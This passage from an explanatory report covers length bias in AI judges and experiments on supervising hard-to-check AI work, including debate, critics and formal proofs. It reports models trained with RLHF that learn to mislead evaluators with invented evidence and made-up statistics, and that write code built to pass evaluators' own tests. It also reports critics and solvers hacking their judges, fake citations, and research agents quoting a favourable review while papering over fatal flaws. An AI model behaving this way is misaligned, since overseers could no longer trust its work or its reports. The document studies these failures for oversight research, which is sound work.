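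(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Answers of 520 and 500 tokens then differ by 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33. If the length term had a coefficient of 1 and the two models were equally strong, the 40-token answer would win about 58% of votes.

Length mattered far more than the other style features. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. Li and colleagues warn that their analysis is observational. An answer that explains its reasoning, for example, may be both longer and better, and the correction then removes some of the credit it deserves.

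*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) shows that correcting an AI judge for length bias can move it much further from human preferences. People preferred deliberately concise answers to AlpacaEval's baseline only 10.8% of the time, while the judge preferred them 16.0% of the time before the correction and 35.2% after it. The paper instead proposes comparing each answer with a baseline answer of similar length, which brought the judge within about one percentage point of human preferences. But people may themselves favour long answers too much, so agreement with them doesn't prove that a correction is right.

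Later rankings have extended these corrections. Scale's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a ranking that adjusts for loading time as well as length and formatting. Chatbot Arena (later LMArena) added a correction for emotional tone after its operators noticed that newer models wrote more expressively. Some recent benchmarks for exam answers and research reports have dropped open comparisons and instead have judges score each answer against a written rubric.

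### A length penalty with side effects

A developer who wants shorter answers can subtract points for length during training. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues tested this with a small Llama model. They trained it with GRPO, a method that generates several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They did four training runs each with penalties of 0, 4 and 8 points per 100 tokens.

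| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Correct answers to open questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 41% |
| Average confidence the model expressed | 80% | 84% |
| Chance that a correct answer came with more confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change. A developer who looked only at length and multiple-choice results would have judged the penalty a success. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy on open questions at their original levels, so the penalty must have caused the changes in both.

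Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*. When a developer stops a model from raising its score in one way, training pushes it towards other features that the reward model scores highly. In this case, pressure to be brief also made the model hedge less, probably because hedging takes words and reward models give confident answers higher scores.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the lost accuracy came from this shift. Confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, and the shorter answers may also have left out reasoning that helped the model get the question right. The experiment used only one small model and one reward model.

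Flattery could become a substitute in the same way. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged at fault in a personal conflict. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after adjusting for model and prompt. A length penalty could therefore favour telling people they were right, although flattery did not increase significantly in the training experiment.

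### Why a fixed set of answers can't settle it

Developers usually test a correction for length bias on a fixed set of answers, checking that the corrected scores no longer correlate with length and still identify the better answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test of this kind can reliably distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer.

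An extension of the best-of-16 example shows why. The score is now the sum of quality, length and confidence, and a developer corrects it by removing the length term. In the test set, the three features are unrelated. In the model she wants to improve, better answers tend to be longer (a correlation of 0.5) and more confident ones shorter (−0.5), while quality and confidence are unrelated. The table shows how far the chosen answer is above the average of the 16, in standard deviations.

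| | Test set, before correction | Test set, after | Her model, before correction | Her model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 1.02 | 1.25 | 1.53 | 1.25 |
| Length | 1.02 | 0 | 1.02 | 0 |
| Confidence | 1.02 | 1.25 | 0.51 | 1.25 |

On the test set, the correction removes the length bias and improves quality. On her own model's answers, it lowers quality, because the length term had been helping to find good answers. It also more than doubles the gain in confidence. She couldn't have discovered this from any score on the test set, because it depends on how these features correlate in her own model's answers.

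To find out, she has to test the correction on her own model's outputs. She can train the model briefly with each version of the reward, or use each version to pick the best of several answers, and then compare the results. Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring at least correctness, length, confidence and flattery, and repeating the test with a starting model from a different family. They prove that such a comparison can distinguish the outcomes if it covers true quality and every misleading feature that matters.

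Neither condition is easy to meet. The tester can miss a feature she didn't think of, and she needs a way to measure quality. TriviaQA comes with correct answers, but a developer who had correct answers for legal opinions would have little need for a reward model. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out substitution. Thirteen didn't measure the quality of the corrected model's outputs.

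They also retested one published correction on five reward models. It reduced the average correlation between reward and length over a whole test set from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter answers, and for three of them this new bias was larger than the old one. Only the bias within a prompt would affect a developer choosing among 16 answers to that prompt.

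### Why studies of current judges disagree

Recent studies of LLM judges have found a preference for long answers, a preference for short ones, and no preference. Much of the disagreement comes from how they measure it. Suppose that a judge's score is quality plus b times length, as before, and that quality and length have a correlation of r in the answers being judged. An answer that is one standard deviation longer than another will then score, on average,

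r + b

points higher. The judge's bias is b, but a study that only compares scores with lengths measures the sum. It can find a strong association when the judge is unbiased, if better answers happen to be longer. It can also find none when the judge is biased, if the longer answers happen to be worse.

In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had six versions of two AI models answer 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams and then grade the answers against rubrics. For every judge, the typical correlation between length and score among answers to the same question was between 0.60 and 0.74. Yet Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna both averaged about 87% of full marks, even though Sonnet's answers were more than twice as long (about 520 characters versus 230). Lin concludes that the judges were rewarding completeness. Within a question, the answer that covers more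 of the rubric is usually both longer and better.

This is plausible, but the comparison across writers involves only two models. If GPT-5.6 Luna's answers had really been five points better and the judges had given five points for length, the averages would also have matched. No human marked the answers, so Lin can't rule this out.

In *DEER*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) found little association between length and score in 800 research reports written by 16 AI systems on 50 topics. The correlation was −0.02, and the rank correlation was 0.10. Within individual topics, the correlation was between −0.2 and 0.2 for 36 of the 50. With only 16 reports per topic, chance alone would put about 23 topics outside that range, so the other 14 are no sign of a bias on particular topics. This is reassuring, but the correlation still measures r + b. If the longest reports tended to be padded, a judge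 biased toward length could give them the same scores as the rest.

Comparing judges with people who rated the same answers removes r, because any real advantage of the longer answers affects both. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. Ten of twelve LLM judges chose the longer answer more often than people did. On average, judges chose it 64.9% of the time and people 60.2%. In ratings of overall quality, judges and people did not differ when the two answers were of similar length, but judges chose the longer one 9.1 percentage points more often than people did when it was at least twice as long. The gap was also larger when the question was which answer sounded more natural (6.5 points) than when it was which was more relevant to the request (1.4 points).

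This subtraction leaves the judge's bias minus the human bias. In Hindi, for example, people chose longer answers especially often, and the judges chose them slightly less often than people did. The method also assumes that people and judges notice the same merits. If a long answer contained a correct detail that the human rater overlooked, a judge that gave credit for it would look biased. *MMReview* (2025) found a similar gap with academic papers, where LLM reviewers gave longer manuscripts higher scores that didn't match human reviewers' scores.

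Adding more judges wouldn't solve the problem, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In Mikhailov and colleagues' data, the five best judges agreed with each other more than with people. When one was wrong, another was wrong on the same comparison 69% of the time. A majority vote among the five did slightly worse than the best judge alone.

### Changing the length and nothing else

A researcher can also set r to zero by changing an answer's length without changing its quality. The experiment with lawyers in *JUDGMENTBENCH* did not include this step. Translation suits this method because the source text determines what the translation should contain.

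In *Penalizing Length*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested six automatic measures of translation quality, including purpose-built models and LLM judges. They started with one or two sentences of professionally revised translation, which they treated as free of errors, and added more from the same document until the passage was five times as long. The longer passages scored lower on every measure, by 1.5 to 13.5 points out of 100 depending on the measure and language.

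This may be partly because these measures estimate how many errors a text contains. A judge that wrongly finds a fault in one correct sentence out of twenty will find at least one in 23% of correct five-sentence passages. The researchers traced the effect in one purpose-built measure to its training data, which contained too few long translations without errors. Adjusting for length during training largely removed the effect.

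In a second experiment, they compared longer and shorter translations of the same text, keeping only the 1,759 pairs that two professional translators had both judged equal in quality. The purpose-built measures tended to rate the shorter version higher, two small LLM judges had almost no preference, and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the longer version about 58% of the time. So LLM judges can penalise a text for having more sentences, and some still choose the wordier of two versions with the same content.

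The kind of text added to an answer can also affect a judge's preference. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini by adding an authoritative-sounding clause with no content to one of two otherwise equal answers, and the judge preferred that answer every time. When the addition was obvious filler, the judge marked the answer down. Counting words can miss this kind of bias towards the appearance of substance.

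This may explain part of the disagreement about the newest judges. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured the effect of length on 21 judges and found roughly a tenth of the effect reported in studies of 2023 models. It used one set of instructions and one measure, based on differences in length. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that all five 2026 LLM judges it tested favoured wordier answers, although their bias towards the first answer had almost disappeared.

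Judges also differ in how they respond to length. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three judges preferred expanded answers, GPT-4o was neutral, and Claude slightly preferred the shorter originals. When the shorter answer was incomplete, all of them chose the complete one at least 88% of the time. A correction that suits one judge can therefore harm another. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Claude Haiku had almost no length bias, and correcting for it reduced the share of the best items it found from 93% to 87%.

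### Wrong answers with more detail

The largest effects come from judges that assess answers about images. In one example from *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026), a judge compared two answers to a question asking for the name of a park in a photograph. One answer correctly said that the photograph didn't show the name, while the other gave a name and claimed it was carved on a bench. The judge chose the second answer, even though the same model said the name wasn't visible when asked the question directly.

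The researchers divided pairs of answers by whether people preferred the more informative one, meaning the one with more explanation, facts or context. On one benchmark, judges' accuracy was 41 to 59 percentage points lower when the less informative answer was the right one. Removing the image barely affected the judges. GPT-4o agreed with people on 66.5% of pairs with the image and 65.5% without it.

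When the researchers equalised the length of the answers, GPT-4o's accuracy gap shrank from 59 points to 45, so length explains only some of it. It may also be harder to see that a detailed answer is wrong than that a vague one is unhelpful, which could explain some of the remaining gap. But the results without the image suggest that judges often choose without checking.

These judges had access to the evidence, and Zou and colleagues raised their accuracy by up to 9.8 points by making them use it. The judge first corrected both answers against the image, then compared the originals with the corrected version.

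### What an answer key does

The corrected version in that method works like an answer key, and Lin's experiments suggest that a key is the most valuable part of a rubric. Judges regraded the answers to twelve exam questions with parts of the rubric missing. The table shows the reliability of their scores, meaning the share of the variation that reflected differences between answers rather than between judges.

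| What the judge had | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Official answer, criteria and descriptions of each mark | 0.88 |
| Official answer only | 0.89 |
| Neither | 0.63 |

Judges also gave higher marks without the official answer, by about 7% of the total. They still separated good answers from poor ones on a maths question they could solve themselves. On questions where they needed the official answer, removing it shrank the differences between writers by about two thirds. A judge with the official answer can check substance easily, so it has less need for proxies such as length.

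The choice of judge also matters less. In the main experiment, it explained only 0.2% of the variation in scores, and the most advanced models graded no more reliably than cheaper ones. This success did not extend to essays. Even with a detailed rubric, judges scored all six writers' essays within 4% of each other, and without human markers Lin can't say whether the essays were equally good or the judges couldn't tell them apart.

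The research reports in *DEER* also had no single correct answer, so experts wrote guidance on what a good report on each topic should cover. Han and colleagues compared LLM judges' scores for 45 reports with specialists' ratings. The correlation was 0.63 when judges gave an overall impression and 0.64 when they used a list of 101 general criteria. With the expert guidance alone it was also 0.63, but with both the guidance and the criteria it rose to 0.73. The correlation between two specialists' ratings was 0.81. Unlike in the exam experiment, the criteria helped here, but only when judges also had the expert guidance.

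This helps to explain why the exam and report studies found less sign of length bias than *PRIMEAPE* did. Their judges could look for specific content, while those in *PRIMEAPE* had to decide which of two answers was more natural or better overall. The studies also used different judges and tests, so nobody has yet shown how much of the difference comes from the rubrics. Neither the exam study nor the report study trained a model to maximise its rubric scores. Lamparth and colleagues' proofs also apply to rubric scores, so a rubric that works for grading could still reward something unwanted when a developer trains a model on it.

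A key is also expensive to write, but the cost can be spread over many reports. If an expert spends five hours at $60 an hour writing guidance for one topic, the cost is $300, or about $19 per report if the guidance is used to grade 16 reports. Grading cost Han and colleagues another $0.50 to $1 per report. Writing a key therefore makes sense for an exam or a benchmark. A client who wants a single report would have to pay the whole $300, and to write the guidance, the expert would have to do part of the research the client wanted to buy.

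## Experiments on overseeing AI work that is hard to check

Much of the work people want from AI has no answer key, which makes it harder to grade. To study how well people can supervise such work, researchers usually take tasks that do have a key and hide it from the evaluators. They can then count how often the evaluators approve wrong answers.

### Ten minutes to judge a program

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder to catch. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem,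 and could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators in both tasks earned more money for correct verdicts, and judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which.

For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgments to train a reward model for programming. Because their evaluators typically tried two or three simple tests per program, the researchers instead rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

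| | Reading, reward from judgments of arguments | Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the share of outputs people approved | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Share of verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, the outputs were correct hardly more often than before. The false positive rate rose by 24.1 and 18.3 percentage points, which the paper's summary writes as percentages. In relative terms, evaluators approved wrong outputs about 60% more often. The rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rises don't come from a change in which questions it missed. Evaluators weren't putting in less effort, either. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times,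 and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model.

Before RLHF, the reading model's errors were often easy to spot. The model might begin by defending one answer and finish by defending the other, or invent evidence unrelated to its claim. After RLHF, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was relevant. In one case, an evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up.

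Wrong programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

### What a higher false positive rate costs

Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and a reviewer approves 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, she approves 45 right ones and 15 wrong ones, so 75% of what she approves is right. If her false positive rate rises from 30% to 54%, about as large a rise as in the reading task, she approves 27 wrong answers, and the share of approved answers that are right falls to 62.5%.

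Her approvals rise from 60 to 72. They would also have risen to 72 if the model had improved from 50 right answers to 70 and her false positive rate had stayed at 30%, but then 87.5% of the approved answers would be right. A developer who sees only the approvals can't tell these two situations apart.

The rise also weakens the incentive to be right. A right answer used to be 60 percentage points more likely to be approved than a wrong one, and is now 36 points more likely. A method that helps with oversight should widen this gap, not just add another signal that makes right and wrong answers more convincing by the same amount.

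### Was the training realistic?

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found serious problems in the code behind the experiment. During training, the software cut each passage to roughly a tenth of its usual length. By GPT-4o's estimate, this left the model without enough information to find the right answer in 86–88% of cases. The reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model learned to pick the same letter almost every time.

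They then reran one of the three settings, the one with Chatbot Arena votes, using a newer model and showing the whole passage to both that model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but again shortened the passages and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose.

In the original training, the model could rarely work out the answer and the reward model couldn't check it, so persuasion was almost the only thing left to improve. According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team defended this as realistic because hurried evaluators can't read long passages either. The defence has some merit for work that evaluators really can't check. But a hurried person who checks even one answer in five still rewards correctness to some extent, whereas these reward models had no passage to check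 answers against.

The evaluators did have the passages, so the measured false positive rates still describe how these particular models affected people. It is unclear how often ordinary RLHF produces such models, because Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluations. They also didn't rerun the programming task, where the reward came from running real tests and so depended at least partly on substance. But the software cut about a third of the problem statements short and limited the length of programs, which may explain some of the dense code.

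The later paper *Machine Bullshit* (2025) is consistent with the original claim, though it doesn't show that people approved more wrong answers. It reports that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80%. In one of its three benchmarks, RLHF also changed the language of responses, increasing empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements.

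Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used an AI judge instead of people in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an LLM judge supplies the reward). They trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems, with a weaker model, Flash Lite, judging its solutions. The judge saw each problem and the whole visible solution, whereas the judges in the reading task lacked some of the material. The model's accuracy on new problems rose to about 73% and then fell with further training, while the judge's scores kept rising.

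This suggests how Wen's and Chandna's results could both hold in practice. Training on an imperfect evaluator may teach a model a lot before it starts doing damage, but without an answer key, nobody can tell when to stop.

### Debate

In a *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker model decides between them. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018, in the hope that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. The judge has to check only the points on which the debaters disagree, not a whole argument. If one says that a contract clause is enforceable and the other cites a statute forbidding it, the judge can read the statute.

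*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier trials of debate, which had mixed results, before presenting its own. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong models helped weaker judges when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further. Another study that year gave debaters no such advantage and found that debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Debaters without such a text can't quote a line from it to settle the matter, so they may have nothing to offer except a better argument.

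In the new trial, Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of claims about ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words. Participants from Prolific chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading the arguments. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half of each began with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

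Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single AI adviser that argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise left accuracy roughly unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. The comparison is less impressive because the debate group started well below the 50% expected from guessing. Its percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, and if all 92 had guessed, their accuracy would be at least as far from 50% as 57.6% is about one time in six.

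Other participants read a debate and then discussed it with each other. Reading the debate raised their accuracy from 52% to 63%, though this increase was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The discussion did not raise accuracy further. Overall, people who had read a debate were right about 61% of the time. Their most confident judgments, 28% of the total, were right 75% of the time, so a developer could use confidence to decide which verdicts to trust, but would have to discard most of them.

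Debate helped AI judges less reliably. When the researchers gave them no prior beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be chance. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. An earlier trial on claims about COVID-19, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), had more success with AI judges. With debate, AI judges given human-like profiles reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for people. The models may have outscored people because they already knew more about COVID-19.

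The single adviser is a useful comparison because it resembles ordinary RLHF, in which a person sees one argument for one answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a study in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result. Such an adviser makes an answer more persuasive but no easier to check, whereas an opponent at least has a reason to point out where the argument fails.

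But the opponent may not know where it fails. Suppose an argument has 100 steps and a competent reader would give each a 99% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that every step is right is only about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰). A debater can therefore have good reason to think the conclusion is wrong and still be unable to point to a faulty step. A judge who examines any one step will probably find it sound. Researchers call this the problem of *obfuscated arguments*, and it removes the main advantage of debate, that the judge needs to check only one point.

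Carro and colleagues mention one proposed remedy, a protocol in which one system breaks a claim into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. The second system can then express a general doubt without finding the error. So far this work is mostly theoretical.

### Critics

A *critique* is simpler than a debate. One model does the work, a second points out possible errors, and the evaluator checks those. If the critic names four doubtful citations in the research report with forty, the client can check those four in one hour instead of all forty in ten. To protect her and still save time, the critic must find most of the real errors and rarely raise false alarms. If the critic finds nothing, that is also a signal, and how much she can trust it depends on how reliably the critic has found errors before.

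Kenton and colleagues added a critic to the maths training described above, with the same model learning to be both solver and critic. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the solver's reward was the share of votes that called the solution correct. The critic's reward was the remaining share, so it gained by persuading the judge that the solution was wrong. Neither reward depended on the answer key.

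| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after reading a critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer key. The gain of two percentage points is small, and the researchers consider it more important that accuracy then stayed near its peak instead of falling. Slower training may account for some of this stability, though it doesn't by itself explain the higher peak. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles balanced, and only half of each batch trained the solver.

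In early attempts, the critic learned to exploit the judge's bias towards longer critiques. It wrote longer ones and won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right. The researchers fixed this by penalising critiques over a set length, which worked for limits of up to 150 words. They admit that a short limit can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle mistake, and they expect critics to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

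*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested models without further training and found that debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. It also cites earlier evidence that larger models are better critics but produce work that is harder to criticise, so the two effects may cancel out.

Wen and colleagues point out that most work on AI assistance for evaluators, unlike one 2022 study of critiques, has not tested it on subtle, misleading mistakes. An AI critic that catches typing errors and missing brackets may not help an evaluator faced with a program written, in effect, to pass her tests.

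### Answers that a weaker checker can follow

A developer can train the model to make its work easier to check, instead of helping the evaluator. Usually, the developer rewards an answer only if it is right and a weaker model can confirm it. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in 2024 with school maths problems. They trained a small model to recognise correct solutions, and a larger one to write correct solutions that the small model would accept and wrong ones that would fool it. As training continued, people with little time became better at judging the honest solutions and worse at judging the deceptive ones.

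Training a model only for correctness doesn't make its answers easy to check. When Wen and colleagues rewarded their reading model only for choosing the right answer, it misled people far less often, but its explanations were generally unconvincing and evaluators tended to say they were unsure. A correct answer is not much use to a client who can't confirm it, because the client has no reason to prefer it to a wrong one.

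Clear explanations are easier for the weaker model to check, but it may also score them highly without checking the reasoning. Training will then produce clear writing whether or not the answers are correct. To keep the weaker model checking, developers have to train it on well-written wrong answers labeled as wrong, which requires problems with known solutions.

A citation lets a reader check a claim in minutes, but it also reassures readers who never look it up. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) observes that checking is the only way to tell an answer that is sourced from one that just looks sourced, and that developers skip this step when they collect preferences. If evaluators only count citations, a model has an incentive to add more of them. Looking up one in ten at random gives it some incentive to cite real sources.

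### Checking the parts

Breaking a task into parts helps if each part is much easier to check than the whole. A client who can't judge a checkout page might still be able to confirm that it adds up the prices, applies a discount code and sends a receipt. She can also give different parts to different people, or the simple ones to an LLM judge.

If a check catches 90% of faulty parts and a program has two of them, the client finds both 81% of the time and at least one 99% of the time. That is good for someone who can't read code, but these figures cover only faults inside a single part. Suppose one part of the page calculates the price correctly and another correctly charges whatever amount the customer's browser sends it. Both parts pass their checks, but a customer who alters the amount before it reaches the second part can buy a coat for a dollar.

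The tests that Wen's evaluators wrote were a rough version of this method. Each test checked one case correctly and with little effort, but the evaluators mistakenly treated a few passes as evidence about all the other cases. The choice of parts therefore also needs checking, which may take as much expertise as judging the whole. If the model that did the work also proposes the parts, anything it left out of the work is likely to be missing from the list too.

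### Research that the original authors rejected

Work can fail even when almost all of its parts are competent. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a certain type of model no longer resembles the data it was built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, and additional credits for experiments. An author of each original paper then reviewed the resulting work as if for a conference.

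The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote two complete papers, with little technical help from people. They also supplied code to reproduce every result. But one paper scored 2 out of 6 ("reject") and the other 1 ("strong reject").

The reviewers objected to decisions that checking the individual steps would not have caught. Both agents tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data, abandoned them when the first results were poor, and settled for a negative finding. One tried a few possible warning signals without success and concluded that no such signal existed. Rerunning its code would have confirmed every number in the paper, but not whether the conclusion followed from them.

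AI critics noticed many of the same faults. The agents sent drafts to an AI reviewer for about fifteen rounds, and it never recommended acceptance. But it listed the fatal problems next to trivial ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. One of the outside review tools was more lenient, and both agents quoted its favourable verdict in their final reports.

Kirgis and colleagues note that both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done as well as the critic. They measured how often the critic approved bad work, but they had no good work to test how often it approved that. A developer would need both figures before using such a critic for training.

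The study is limited because it covers two papers, the reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and each reviewer had already answered the question in their own way. The core team also discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without people. A rerun of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar failings, but stronger models or better tools might do better. The researchers have published the reviews, and the material for one of the two projects, so that other experts can judge for themselves.

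The effort behind this verdict may matter more for oversight than the verdict itself. The reviewers had spent months on the same question and could in effect check the work against their own papers. Ordinary conference reviewers are much less reliable. When NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and Kirgis and colleagues report that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round.

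### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has a check that takes little effort and is almost free of error. In a *formal proof*, someone writes the theorem and every step of its proof in a language that a computer can read, and a program such as Lean confirms that each step follows from the rules. The result does not depend on the proof's elegance or its author's credentials.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had solved ten problems on which there had been no major progress for at least ten years. Quartz (2026) reported that the company published a 249-page manuscript with Lean proofs of all ten, and that the proofs contained no "sorry", the word that marks a missing step in Lean. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the mathematical arguments came from the model and that people helped to prepare the manuscripts and formalise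 the proofs. Six months earlier, OpenAI had released proof attempts for a set of research-level problems, and its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) warned that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

With a formal proof, the expert no longer has to follow the argument, but she still has to confirm that the theorem in Lean is the one the manuscript claims to prove. If a definition accidentally describes an object that can't exist, any statement about "all such objects" is true and easy to prove. She should also check which assumptions the proof uses, because an author can add an unproven claim as an axiom without writing "sorry". Lean can list these assumptions, and reading the definitions usually takes far less time than reading the proof, but both checks require someone who knows the field.

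Formal proof also doesn't show whether a result is new or interesting, as Arkolith's *OpenAI Astra Puts AI Math Claims on a Proof Clock* points out. Judging that became a larger task in October, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). Many came with Lean proofs. The Next Web reported that OpenAI said the rest could contain errors. If a mathematician took a day to judge the importance of each manuscript, all 722 would take about three working years, even if every proof were correct.

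Lean also makes it safe to try many times. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI hadn't said how many problems its model had attempted without success in August. That number matters for estimating how capable the model is, but a hundred failures wouldn't make the ten proofs less valid. With a fallible reviewer, more attempts make it more likely that a wrong answer is approved. If she approves 5% of wrong answers and a model submits 20 different ones, the chance that at least one gets through is 64%, assuming her mistakes are independent. Training and best-of-16 selection both involve many attempts, so they are much safer with a check like Lean than with a reviewer who is usually right.

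Few other kinds of work can be checked this way. Programmers can prove that code meets a written specification, but nobody has formally defined a sound legal opinion or a good experiment on language model personas.

### When nobody knows the answer

Most of these trials depend on somebody knowing the answer. Several people with no time limit supplied the answers to the reading questions, and the maths problems had known solutions. Researchers made the work hard to check by limiting the evaluator's time, hiding a text from her, or choosing a weak judge. Wen's evaluators could have read the passage properly if they had been given an afternoon. A client with a question at the edge of current research might not learn the answer in a year, and in that case checking takes a lot of work and nobody knows how much.

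The results may also not carry over to stronger systems. Tasks with known answers are ones somebody could solve, so they are probably easier to check than average. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites a study of oversight in four games. In that study, debate worked best for a given difference in ability between the overseer and the system, but success rates in all four games fell as the system became stronger.

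A company can measure a reviewer's accuracy without knowing all the answers by planting errors in otherwise sound work. If she approves eight of twenty reports with a planted error, her false positive rate on such errors is 40%. The company could do this regularly at little cost.

But planted errors may differ from the ones that training produces. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. When given one faulty and one sound program from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write faulty code, the detector identified the faulty one 99.3% of the time. On their own RLHF-trained model, where nobody had planted the errors, it did little better than guessing. So a reviewer who catches every planted error may still approve mistakes that a model has learned to hide, though one who misses planted errors is almost certainly missing others too.
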